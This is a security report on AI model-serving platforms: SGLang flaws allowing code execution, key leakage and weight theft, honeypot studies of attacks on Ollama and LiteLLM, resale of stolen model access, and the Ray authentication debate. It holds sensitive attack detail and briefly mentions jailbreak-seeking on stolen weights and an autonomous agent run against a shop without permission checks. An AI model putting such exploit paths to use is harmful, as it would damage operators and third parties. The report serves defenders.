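On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published note VU#281278 on six flaws in SGLang that Apoorv Dayal had reported. Most could be exploited without a key. CERT/CC had no patches to recommend and had not managed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers, but it noted that they had started work on one underlying cause. The scores below come from Wiz's *CVE-2026-15978*, an AI-generated report that gives no score for the adapter flaw.

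| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | Run code through a route that loads adapters | None stated | Not given |
| CVE-2026-15971 | Run code through a debugging tool that saves internal data | The operator has enabled the tool | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-15976 | Run code through a route that replaces weights | The server loads weights in an unsafe format | 9.8 |
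| CVE-2026-15974 | Read local files and reach internal services through an image link | The server accepts images | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-15977 | Read the server's keys | The operator has set only an administrative key | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-15978 | Copy the model's weights | The operator has set no keys | 7.5 |

The adapter and weight-replacement flaws both involve pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. Like dill, which extends it, pickle can run code when a program unpacks the data. SGLang tried to secure the adapter route with a list of forbidden functions, but the list was incomplete. A list of permitted functions would have been safer because it would have blocked any function the developers had not thought of.

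When loading weights through the weight-replacement route, SGLang first looks for safetensors files, a format that stores only data. If it finds none, it falls back to older PyTorch files, which can contain pickle data and so can run code when loaded. This fallback helps people with old models, but it let a caller who could choose the model also choose what code the server ran.

The SGLang image flaw was on the ordinary chat route, so blocking the management and debug interfaces would not have stopped it. The server fetched whatever image address a client supplied, including internal addresses and local files. vLLM also fetches images from links, but it can be set to accept only links to approved domains. Its developers recommend setting that list of domains and turning off redirects, since an approved site could otherwise redirect the server to an internal address.

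CERT/CC advised operators to keep SGLang off untrusted networks, block routes they did not use and change `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, a setting that by default let SGLang's processes exchange pickle data. Limiting network access was probably the most useful measure, because it helped against all six flaws and did not depend on SGLang's own checks.

### The administrative key that SGLang disclosed

CVE-2026-15977 affected operators who had taken care to protect the management interface. An operator on an internal network might set SGLang's administrative key but no client key, so that any application can send prompts and only administrators can replace weights. In July 2026, SGLang's list of startup options described the server-information route as protected by the administrative key.

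MITRE's *CVE-2026-15977* (2026) reports that the route returned the server's keys in that configuration. It also returned information about the private key file for encrypted connections. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15977* states that remote attackers could access the leaked data without authentication. Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore read the administrative key and use it on the routes it was supposed to protect.

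The route seems to have had two faults: it did not require the administrative key, and its response contained secrets that no caller needed. Even with a working access check, returning the key serves no purpose because an administrator already has it. Correcting either fault would have kept the key from unauthorized callers.

The access check may have failed because the route looked only for a client key, and the operator had not set one. MITRE classifies the flaw as insufficiently protected credentials but does not describe the code, so this is a guess based on the condition in its record. If the guess is right, setting both keys would have kept out anyone without a key, but any application with the client key might still have been able to read the administrative key. Even operators who set both keys on an affected version should therefore replace the administrative key.

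INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15977* (2026) also gives the flaw a score of 7.5. The score understates the combined risk, as with the LiteLLM faults that Obsidian Security chained. Someone with the administrative key could replace the model, and on a version with the unsafe weight loader they could probably also run code on the machine.

An operator should upgrade before changing the keys, because an affected server would disclose the new keys in the same way. If the startup settings included the password for the private key file, the operator should also replace that key and its certificate. An attacker would need the file as well as the password to get the key, and the image flaw could let them read files on the same server.

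SGLang now also accepts the administrative key as an environment variable. This keeps the key out of the launch command, which other users of the machine may be able to see. Using the variable would not necessarily have prevented the leak, because the server might copy it into the same settings that the route returned. It is more reliable for the operator to call the route without a key and with a client key, and check that neither response contains a secret.

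### Copying a model through its control routes

CVE-2026-15978 meant that, on an SGLang server with no keys, anyone could use two routes to send the model's weights to their own machine. One route prepared a broadcast of the weights through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, and the other started the transfer. Such transfers are useful within a training cluster, where several machines need the same version of a model.

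MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* classifies this as missing authentication for a critical function. The routes worked as their developers intended but were open to a caller who should not have had access, whereas the key leak depended on a mistake in what the response contained.

An attacker can copy an entire model out of a network quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Transferring them takes just under two minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. A daily review of network traffic would find the theft only after it was complete, so blocking unexpected outgoing connections is more useful than looking for them later.

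If the company serves an unmodified public model, a thief gains little by stealing the weights, because anyone can download them. Theft of a model trained on the company's own data is more serious, because a competitor could use it without paying for the training, and an attacker could study it at leisure to find prompts that get past its safeguards or reveal the training data. The company cannot revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen key.

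INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) also rates this flaw 7.5. Wiz reported a demonstrated attack but no confirmed use of it against real servers, and the flaw was not in the KEV catalogue at the time of its report. However, thefts may be difficult to confirm because a server keeps working when it copies its weights to another machine, and an operator who does not log control requests or outgoing traffic may have no record of the transfer.

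Wiz recommends setting keys as an immediate workaround. A client key alone may not have been enough on an affected version, because the routes might have accepted any application that held it. Setting both keys would not have been fully reliable either, because of the leak in the server-information route. A firewall that limits incoming control requests and outgoing connections to the training cluster avoids both uncertainties.

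### Fixes since July

SGLang has improved since CERT/CC's note, at least for some routes. According to its July documentation, callers needed the administrative key only if the operator had set one, so without a key these routes were open to everyone. According to its documentation in late November, routes such as weight replacement refuse every caller, including the operator, unless the operator has set an administrative key and the caller presents it. The ordinary client key does not unlock them.

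The change doesn't cover every control route. Clearing the cache requires the administrative key only if the operator has set one. SGLang's description doesn't mention the two weight-copying routes or whether the server-information route still returns keys.

It is less clear whether the six flaws have been patched. MITRE's records for the key leak and the weight-copying flaw list versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. Version 0.5.16 came out on 25 July (SGLang, 2026), five days before CERT/CC reported that no patches were available. Either CERT/CC had not yet examined 0.5.16, or that version did not contain the fixes and MITRE's limit is only the last version that someone had tested.

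Wiz's August report lists a fix for five of the six flaws and advises operators to use a version later than 0.5.15. It omits CVE-2026-15969, the adapter flaw, which might only mean that its list was incomplete. Since the report is AI-generated and does not name a fixed version, it is weak evidence that any particular release is safe.

A scanner may report SGLang 0.5.15.post1, released on 14 July, as unaffected because Python's version rules place it after 0.5.15. But nothing in MITRE's records suggests that it contains the fixes.

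Operators should install a release much later than 0.5.16, which is easy because SGLang has published a new version about every two weeks. The release history lists seven versions after 0.5.16 by 30 October, ending with 0.5.23. Operators should also keep ordinary clients blocked from the adapter, weight and server-information routes, since it is unclear from SGLang's current documentation whether all six flaws have been fixed.

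## How exposed platforms are found and attacked

Most evidence about attacks on model-serving platforms comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what visitors do. Most published figures count probes, such as requests for a server's list of models, rather than break-ins, where a visitor runs a program on the server. Even when someone breaks into a decoy, the owner loses little because it holds no real secrets, so proof of loss has to come from real systems, such as the proxy in Microsoft's investigation.

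### Counting exposed servers

The most thorough recent count of exposed servers covers Ollama, an inference server popular for running models on personal computers. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach its port can send prompts and delete or replace models. A direct installation listens only on the loopback address, but the standard Docker command and many tutorials open the server to the network.

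Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public IPv4 address space for Ollama every day for a year and counted each address that gave a valid response. On the last day, 13 February 2026, they found 16,059. Over the year they found 152,137 different addresses, but about a quarter responded on only one day. Some servers probably changed address and were counted more than once. The scan missed servers on IPv6 or on other ports.

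*Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, gives a larger figure, 175,108 hosts. This total is also cumulative, covering 293 days, and 36 per cent of the hosts appeared only once. The number of Ollama servers an attacker could reach on a given day is much closer to 16,000.

Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to vLLM, which has different defaults. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) cites a broader survey that found 320,102 reachable LLM services across 15 programs. Many of the services had no authentication.

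Exposed servers also tend to stay unpatched. Xu and colleagues followed addresses running Ollama versions with known flaws. For each of five flaws, at most 2.9 per cent of the affected addresses had a fixed version by the end of the study, while 30 to 65 per cent had disappeared. For some flaws, the overall share of vulnerable servers fell, mainly because new servers with newer software replaced old ones.

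### From a scan to a list of targets

Attackers can find exposed servers without scanning the internet themselves, because services such as Shodan and Censys publish searchable scan results. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a study for Pillar Security, found that one group tested servers an average of two to eight hours after public scans. The group may have watched the published results or run its own scanner.

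Some attackers look for LiteLLM specifically. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes one who accidentally sent a Codex session through a Zenity decoy. The session revealed a program the attacker had built to find public LiteLLM proxies, along with some of its results.

Once attackers have a server's address, they usually check which models it offers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88 per cent, in eleven days. Whoever used those addresses tried more than 73 models and asked simple questions, such as how many states the United States has. A correct answer confirms that a real model is responding, and such questions are unlikely to trigger an alert.

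GreyNoise believes a professional attacker was looking for misconfigured proxies that would give access to commercial models. Both addresses had previously been used to attack other software, which supports this view. The sessions do not show whether the attacker later broke into any real proxy.

A separate campaign in the same data tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers. GreyNoise says security researchers or bug-bounty hunters were "probably" responsible, although the scale was suspicious. GreyNoise's total of 91,403 "attack sessions" may therefore include sessions by people who meant no harm.

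*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a later study of Ollama, also found mostly probing. Its four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses over 84 days. About 79 per cent asked only for information about the server or its models. Another 3,983 were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models, and some of those contained instructions for mining cryptocurrency.

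Interest in MCP tool servers seems to have grown quickly. In November 2025, mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* quoted GreyNoise as finding no attacks specific to MCP on its decoys. By late January 2026, Cohen and Fogel attributed 60 per cent of the traffic on their own decoys to a campaign looking for MCP servers. The two sets of decoys were different, so these findings do not measure the increase.

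### Attempts on LiteLLM's management interface

Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to the administrative routes of its LiteLLM decoys. About 1,000 of them went to the settings route affected by CVE-2026-35029, a flaw that anyone with a valid key could exploit.

The visitors tried several ways to take control or gather information:

- guessing common master keys, or sending no key at all;
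- changing a setting so that the proxy would reveal a file of secrets;
- creating client keys or a new administrator account;
- listing existing keys, users, teams and spending;
- deleting models.

Requests from different addresses concentrated on different routes. Some visitors also tried to gain administrator rights with a method that works only on JavaScript programs, but LiteLLM is written in Python. They may have been reusing tools written for other targets.

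Zenity Labs saw no low-privilege keys in the traffic it presents as abuse of the settings-route flaw. Nearly all the requests carried either no key or a common master key, and a caller who guesses the master key correctly does not need the flaw.

Zenity's wider network of decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts on AI systems. Almost 3,000 of them, from more than 20 addresses, tried to steal the master key and provider keys by abusing LiteLLM's connection test. Zenity Labs counted more than 2,000 requests between April and June in a separate post on this campaign. The two figures probably cover much of the same traffic.

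### How soon attacks follow an advisory

The best-documented interval between disclosure and attack is for CVE-2026-42208, the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's key lookup. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig recorded its first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory entered GitHub's global database. The advisory appeared at 16:17 UTC on 24 April, and the attempt came at 04:24 UTC on 26 April.

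The Hacker News (2026) gives the interval as 26 hours and 7 minutes and puts the attempt at 16:17 on 26 April. Those figures are inconsistent, and 16:17 is when the advisory entered the database.

LiteLLM released the fixed version on 19 April and published the advisory on its own GitHub page the next day. An operator who followed LiteLLM's releases had about a week to upgrade before the first attempt Sysdig recorded, while one who relied on automated alerts from the global database had a day and a half.

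Intervals for other LiteLLM flaws also depend on which events researchers compare.

| Flaw | Published in 2026 | First recorded activity | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings route (CVE-2026-35029) | 6 April | General probing on 7 April | 1 day |
| Settings route (CVE-2026-35029) | 6 April | Attempts to read secret files on 5 May | 29 days |
| Guardrail filter (CVE-2026-40217) | 10 April | Attempts to exploit the filter | Within 5 days |
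| Key lookup (CVE-2026-42208) | 20 April, on LiteLLM's page | SQL injection on 26 April | 5 days 7 hours |
| Key lookup (CVE-2026-42208) | 24 April, in the global database | SQL injection on 26 April | 36 hours 7 minutes |

Each interval comes from one company's decoys. Attackers may have reached other servers earlier, so operators should not treat 36 hours as a safe period for upgrading.

In the attempts on the key lookup, the attacker went straight for the database tables that hold client keys, provider credentials and the proxy's settings. When the first table name did not work, they tried the exact name that LiteLLM uses, which suggests that they or their tool had information about its database design. About 20 minutes after the first series ended, requests from a second address repeated much of it in 25 seconds.

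Sysdig saw no later use of stolen keys, and Clark writes that the finding is "not a confirmed compromise". SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reported that someone had exploited the flaw to access sensitive tables, but Sysdig's account shows only that the attacker tried to read them.

### Successful entry on decoys

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* provides stronger evidence of what happens after an attacker gets in. Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several programs for building AI agents. It does not say how many attacks it recorded, but it describes individual intrusions in detail.

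Attackers used the flaw in LiteLLM's tool test to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their code then returned a valid tool-server response, so the connection test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the miner's files while the program kept running in memory, which left little evidence on disk.

On LiteLLM decoys, attackers also searched the running program's memory for the master key, which a general-purpose password stealer might have missed if the key existed only there. They used the example master key to ask which model was responding, perhaps to decide whether to steal the provider key or just use the model. Other visitors used the MCP session flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to request the list of models with a made-up token.

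Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a similar attack on a decoy that never runs code it receives. Three addresses sent 601 requests to the decoy's LiteLLM tool-test routes, each carrying a program to steal credentials. The program would have searched for about 80 named settings and requested credentials from cloud services. A version that arrived three days after the first could also search Azure and Kubernetes.

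This program would have returned the stolen data in the ordinary reply to the tool-test request. Wiz observed the same method on its decoys. Blocking unexpected outgoing connections would not stop such a theft, because the data leaves over the connection the attacker opened to the proxy.

Wiz also cites outside researchers who link the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine the tool-test flaw with BadHost. Wiz does not name any victims or describe their losses.

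### Selling and using stolen model access

Stolen access to a model is valuable even if the attacker finds no other secrets. Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for this theft, and *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, also from Sysdig, defines it as obtaining access to an LLM illegally. In the first case Sysdig described, in Brucato's *LLMjacking* (2024), attackers used stolen cloud credentials to target ten hosted model services. They intended to sell the access while the owner of the cloud account paid for it.

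Cohen and Fogel describe a more organised version of this trade. Scanners find exposed servers, and a second set of machines tests whether the servers work without a key or with a common one. A website called silver.inc then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent and takes payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

At those discounts, a customer pays $40 to $60 for model use that would normally cost $100. If the seller sends the requests through a stolen provider key, the key's owner gets the full $100 bill. If the requests go to a self-hosted server, the server's owner loses computing time instead.

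Cohen and Fogel connect the testing to silver.inc through shared network infrastructure. This is good evidence that the seller was looking for exposed servers, but it does not show how much of the access it sold came from them. Discounted access also has other sources. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a wider market of unofficial services whose customers want lower prices or live in countries where providers restrict access, and it does not claim that all of these services use stolen accounts.

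Attackers also use the models themselves. CyberInsider reported that most prompts Sysdig captured in 2024 were for role-playing conversations. Zenity's more recent decoys attracted more demanding work. One group that had run out of paid credits used a decoy as a backup for a system with five AI agents.

Another attacker used a Zenity decoy to run Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, against a French online shop. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. If the decoy had been a real proxy, the model provider would have recorded the requests under the proxy owner's account.

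### Why the totals cannot be added

The studies counted different things on different kinds of decoy, and some of their periods overlap.

| Study | Decoys | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | Several kinds of AI server | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Zenity Labs | LiteLLM's administrative routes | February to June 2026 | About 3,900 requests |
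| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 14 services, including LiteLLM | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests |
| Elzer and colleagues | Ollama | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests |

Two totals may not be comparable even when both count "sessions". Elzer and colleagues group requests from the same address and client program into one session until there is a 30-minute gap, so an address using one client program could start at most about 48 sessions a day. At that rate, GreyNoise's two busiest addresses would have produced at most about 1,000 sessions in eleven days, but GreyNoise counted 80,469. GreyNoise must be using a much narrower unit, perhaps a single request or connection.

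Some attackers also appear in more than one study. One of GreyNoise's two busiest addresses, with 30,514 sessions, is the address that Cohen and Fogel identify as silver.inc's testing machine, so adding the two studies' totals to estimate the number of attackers would count it twice. Cohen and Fogel's daily average is also uncertain. They report 972 sessions a day, which implies 36 days of recording, but they give the period as 40 days, which would make the average 875.

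A decoy's design also affects its traffic. Elzer and colleagues ran simple decoys alongside others that gave more realistic answers. The simple ones received 2.3 times as many requests, although similar numbers of addresses visited each kind. A few persistent visitors accounted for much of the difference. Only 8 per cent of the addresses contacted all four decoys, so a study with one decoy would have missed many of them.

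None of these totals shows how many real servers attackers have broken into. That would require knowing how many servers are exposed, how many of them have the relevant fault, and how many of the faulty ones attackers reach before the operator fixes them. A decoy may accept a common key or imitate an old version on purpose, so a request that succeeds against it may fail against a real server. In Wiz's scan, nine in ten public LiteLLM proxies refused the example master key, so even thousands of attempts with that key would fail against them.

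Decoys can also miss thefts. Hammouchi and Lenzini planted false credentials and recorded no use of them in eight weeks. They explain that this method works only after attackers have found the credentials, so the result does not show that stolen keys go unused.

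## Whether a private network is enough protection

A firewall in front of a control interface helps even when the software's own checks are faulty. Some developers argue that an interface on a private network needs no authentication of its own. This argument depends on the network staying private, and in practice many unexpected callers get into it. Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, is the best-documented test of the argument. Its maker, Anyscale, defended leaving an interface without authentication in 2023, offered optional authentication in 2025, and began turning it on by default in October 2026.

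### The argument for leaving authentication out

Users send programs, called jobs, to a Ray cluster, which runs them. Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, published an advisory on three flaws in Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. One was missing authentication (CVE-2023-48022), which let anyone who could reach the job interface run code on the cluster.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) covers this flaw and four others. The company had fixed the other four but argued that the missing authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can run code there. Anyscale wrote that "Ray's security boundary is outside of the Ray cluster", and that operators must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster.

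Anyscale's other reason was that built-in authentication might give users "the facade of security" and lead them to neglect securing the network. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as a second layer.

Ray's security documentation makes developers responsible for deciding which applications need to be separate, and platform providers responsible for isolating them. Ray itself doesn't control what different developers may do on the same cluster.

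A login check could still stop someone who has got onto the network from using the cluster, but it should not be the only protection. As Anyscale correctly says, it cannot isolate users from each other, because two people who can both run code on a machine can interfere with each other however they logged in.

Requiring a token on a job interface adds little delay, because comparing a short token takes far less time than starting a job. Inconvenience is a stronger objection, since every machine and user then needs a copy of the token.

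### The ShadowRay attacks

Attackers took over Ray clusters that operators had left open. De Yeager's *ShadowRay 2.0* dates the first wave, known as ShadowRay, from September 2023 to March 2024. If the start date is right, the attacks began about two months before Anyscale's statement.

Researchers at the security company Oligo told Anyscale that they had evidence of these attacks. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* describes the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and offers tools for checking whether a cluster is exposed. It also says that the clusters Anyscale hosts for customers were not affected, because they have authentication enabled. The open-source version had no login check at the time.

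Attacks continued despite the tools. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that Oligo found in early November 2025. The attackers exploited the same missing authentication to turn clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. According to De Yeager, they used the clusters' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

The two campaigns are strong evidence that operators often fail to isolate Ray, even after two years of warnings. They provide less evidence about isolated clusters, because an attacker scanning the internet would never have found them.

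The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2023-48022* marks the flaw as disputed and gives Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. A security scanner that omits disputed entries would therefore not warn the operator of an open cluster about it.

### How callers get onto a private network

Some interfaces become public by accident. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a scan in which the security company Intruder found platforms for building AI agents open to the internet without authentication, including some that their users "clearly thought were internal". Intruder is guessing at what the users thought, but it also found more than 90 exposed instances in sectors such as government and finance, and the owners of those instances probably did not intend to let strangers edit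 their chatbots.

An operator may also not know what is running on a rented machine. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found an NVIDIA monitoring tool open to the internet on more than 2,000 GPU servers belonging to about 300 organisations. The tool showed what hardware each organisation had and how heavily the hardware was used, and strangers could crash the tool through a flaw that NVIDIA has since fixed. Lava's co-founder Kadkoda said that customers often don't know what they are "inheriting or exposing" when they rent GPU capacity.

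In other cases the maintainers' own settings open the interface. Ruflo is an open-source program for coordinating coding agents. *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Ruflo's standard Docker Compose file exposed 233 tools, including one that runs commands, on every network interface without authentication. An operator who followed the official set-up was exposed unless a firewall blocked the port. The maintainer issued a fix within 24 hours of the report. From version 3.16.3, the tools listen only on the loopback address by default.

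#### Neighbours on the same network

Blocking access from the internet doesn't stop machines inside the network from reaching a server. Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) says in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that each host and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". If a Ray cluster without authentication shares an office network with 300 laptops, an intruder who controls any one of them can run code on the cluster. Saglam therefore advises drawing the boundary as tightly as the work allows.

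The loopback address restricts access more tightly than a private network does, but it does not separate people who share a machine. The documentation for Ray's next version assumes that a development machine has a single user, or that its owner trusts everyone who uses it. Many university and company GPU servers have several users.

#### Requests sent through another program

An outsider can also get a program already inside the private network to send the request. SGLang's image-link flaw allowed this because a client could give the server an internal address to fetch. A firewall would treat that request as coming from the inference server and may well permit it.

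A web browser can also carry an attacker's requests to a private service. CVE-2025-62593 let malicious web pages reach Ray on developers' own machines this way. Ray was meant to refuse requests from web pages by checking a header in which browsers normally identify themselves, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that header. Browsers also restrict what a page from one site may do with another, but Saglam explains that researchers got round this with DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server and later to the developer's machine, so the browser treats the malicious page and the local copy of Ray as one site.

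If a developer running Ray opened such a page or saw a malicious advertisement, an attacker could therefore run commands on their machine. Chrome blocked the header change that the attack required. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies a deadline of 20 August.

This attack is the hardest case for the trusted-network argument, because the developer may have had no port open to the network. A token would have stopped it, because the malicious page can reach Ray but cannot read or guess the token.

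### Outside traffic that looks local

Some programs require a login from other machines but not from their own. They usually check the address a connection comes from and let in anything from the loopback address. This works until the operator puts a reverse proxy on the same machine. The proxy accepts each request from the internet and opens a new connection to the program from the loopback address, so every visitor looks local.

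Reverse proxies can pass on a visitor's real address in a header. But a visitor can write the same header, so the program has to check that its own proxy set the value. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58122* (2026) describes a flaw in Hermes WebUI, a web interface for an AI agent, which did not check this. A stranger could put a loopback address in the header and reach set-up functions meant for local users. They could then replace the provider keys with their own or make the server contact internal services. The flaw scores 9.3 under CVSS version 4, and version 0.51.307 of Hermes WebUI fixes it.

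OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant, could let a reverse proxy handle login and accept the user's identity from a header if the request came from an address on a list of trusted proxies. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that when the proxy ran on the same machine, the loopback address had to be on that list. Any other program on the machine could then impersonate the proxy by sending a header that named any user.

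Version 2026.5.18 fixes this by rejecting forwarded requests from the loopback address unless the operator explicitly allows them. SecureLayer7 says operators who allow them should also require a header that only the proxy can produce, such as a signed statement.

GPUStack, which manages clusters of GPUs, seems to have made the same kind of mistake. Brandefense's *AI Gateway Exploitation* (2026) mentions a bypass, CVE-2026-102895, that relied on trust in the loopback address, and reports that the flaw is in the KEV catalogue. It does not name the affected or fixed versions or explain how a request could appear local. Because this is only a passing mention by a security company, GPUStack's maintainers and the KEV entry are more reliable sources for which version to install.

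A separate GPUStack flaw is more clearly documented. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-58658*, versions up to 2.2.1 left log and debug routes open on the port of each worker, the program that runs models on one machine. Anyone who could connect could read prompts and answers, change logging settings and view memory-profiling data. The developers have since fixed the code, but updating for one of these GPUStack flaws does not necessarily fix the other.

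Operators can avoid most of these faults by requiring a login from local callers too. If a program cannot do that, the reverse proxy should block requests to routes that trust local callers and overwrite any forwarding header that a visitor sends.

### Ray's current default

Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication in November 2025, almost two years after Anyscale promised it. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) said the feature would ship "as an opt-out", which normally means it is on by default, but it was off by default. A team that read only the announcement might have upgraded and assumed that its cluster now required a token.

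The defaults have changed since then, as Ray's documentation describes. A cluster's head node is the machine that coordinates the others.

| Ray version | Python script starts a cluster on its own machine | Operator starts a head node by command, with no token |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token authentication available | No token authentication available |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Starts open | Starts open |
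| 2.59 and 2.60 | Creates a token and requires it | Starts open, with a warning in the log |
| 2.61 (planned) | Creates a token and requires it | Refuses to start |

PyPI listed 2.60.1 as the newest release on 29 November 2026, so the stricter default had not yet reached users. An operator who started a head node without a token that day got an open cluster and a log message. ShadowRay exploited this set-up. A production cluster is still less protected than a script on a laptop, which gets a token automatically.

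Most installations are probably older still. pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics, dates version 2.59.0 to 2 October 2026. Versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up at least 53 per cent of downloads in the quarter covered. That figure includes automated builds and comes from soon after 2.59.0 was released, so it cannot show how quickly operators are moving to the new default.

The token also has limits. Everyone on a cluster shares the same one, it never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted in a file. Ray also sends it unencrypted over plain HTTP, so someone who can watch the network can copy it. Ray's documentation still tells operators to isolate the cluster and describes the token as an extra measure. Anyscale's original worry about false confidence was reasonable, but a warning in the documentation addresses it better than leaving out the token check.

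### Refusing to start without a key

Ray 2.61 will require a server to have a strong key before it starts, as critics of the trusted-network argument have long recommended. The main reason is that an operator will immediately notice and fix a server that fails to start, but a server that starts unprotected works normally, so the first sign of trouble may be an intruder.

Operators also have little time to fix an open default before attackers look for it. PraisonAI, a framework for running several AI agents together, included an older server with authentication switched off in its code. According to The Hacker News' *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Auth Bypass Targeted Within Hours of Disclosure* (2026), the advisory appeared at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026, and Sysdig saw the first request aimed at the flaw at 17:40. The scanner only checked whether the server was open and ran no agents, but an operator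 who read the advisory the next morning would have been too late to avoid being found.

A strict default has real costs, and Ray's documentation for 2.61 shows several of them:

- **Broken first attempts.** The usual command for starting a head node fails until the user has created a token with another command.
- **Lockouts.** A machine with no token, or a different one, cannot join the cluster. In version 2.59, a worker could fail to join even when the right token was on the same machine, because worker nodes did not turn authentication on automatically.
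- **More copies of the key.** Every machine, every user's computer and, by default, the monitoring system needs the token.

Lockouts can also affect careful operators. Some may already have a reverse proxy that adds a login header to requests before passing them to Ray. If they turn off tokens in Ray 2.61 and keep relying on the proxy, Ray's dashboard will reject those requests until the proxy removes the header.

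The extra copies of keys are probably the most serious drawback, because people under pressure paste keys into scripts, and scripts end up in repositories. Partly for this reason, Ray recommends keeping the token in a file outside the project, and it warns users not to put the token on a command line. A server that requires a key but accepts any value would also add little protection, as LiteLLM's example key showed.

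Software can do much of this work. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*, the TorchServe inference server turns authorisation on by default and writes new keys to a file when it starts. Saglam (2025) describes how KubeRay, which runs Ray on Kubernetes, can generate a token for each cluster and deliver it to the machines. Ray's own launcher for cloud clusters will do the same in version 2.61. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* presents strong security as the default for Ray on its OpenShift AI 3.0 platform.

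Generating a random key is therefore a better default than requiring the user to set one. The server works from the first command, and nobody has to invent a key or copy one from a guide. Operators can still turn off authentication on an isolated test machine, but they have to do so deliberately.

### Maintainers' and operators' responsibility

Anyscale blamed open clusters on how they were configured, and press reports often do the same. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* attributes the exposed servers to their users, because Ollama's default setting keeps it off the network. That is fair to users who knowingly changed the setting, but less fair to those who only ran the standard Docker command. Ruflo's operators had even less choice, since the official file exposed the tools.

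Maintainers choose the defaults for the many users who will not read the security page, but only operators can control who can reach the machine. When an interface can run code, it is reasonable to expect both to help secure it, especially since adding a random token takes the maintainer little work.

Whether a reported flaw counts as a CVE depends heavily on the maintainers' view. In 2025, the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to Ray's decision to leave token authentication off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck later withdrew the number at MITRE's request, because the report did not identify a valid flaw under the vendor's security model. The report also overlapped with the disputed CVE from 2023.

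PraisonAI's maintainers, by contrast, published an advisory about their own disabled authentication, and it kept its CVE number. A scanner can therefore give very different results for two products with much the same default. Operators should test whether an interface accepts a request without a key, whatever the CVE records contain.

### Official rules on default credentials

Governments mostly advise on this subject rather than regulate it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, issued in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency, CISA and agencies from four other countries, is the guidance that applies most directly to model servers. CISA also runs a Secure by Design pledge for software makers. Britain has a law on passwords for consumer devices, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most commercial hardware and software.

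| Text | What it asks | Whom it binds, and from when |
|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Authentication and authorisation on the programming interfaces that an AI system exposes | Nobody; it is advice to organisations that deploy AI systems |
| Secure by Design pledge | Measurable progress on reducing default passwords within a year of signing | Nobody by law; companies have been able to sign since May 2024 |
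| British product security law | Passwords that are unique to each device or that the user sets | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer connected devices, since 29 April 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access | Mainly manufacturers that supply products in the EU, from 11 December 2027 |

BOD 26-04, the CISA directive behind the August deadline for Ray, binds federal civilian agencies but covers only patching known flaws. An agency could meet that deadline by upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 and still run a cluster that doesn't require a token.

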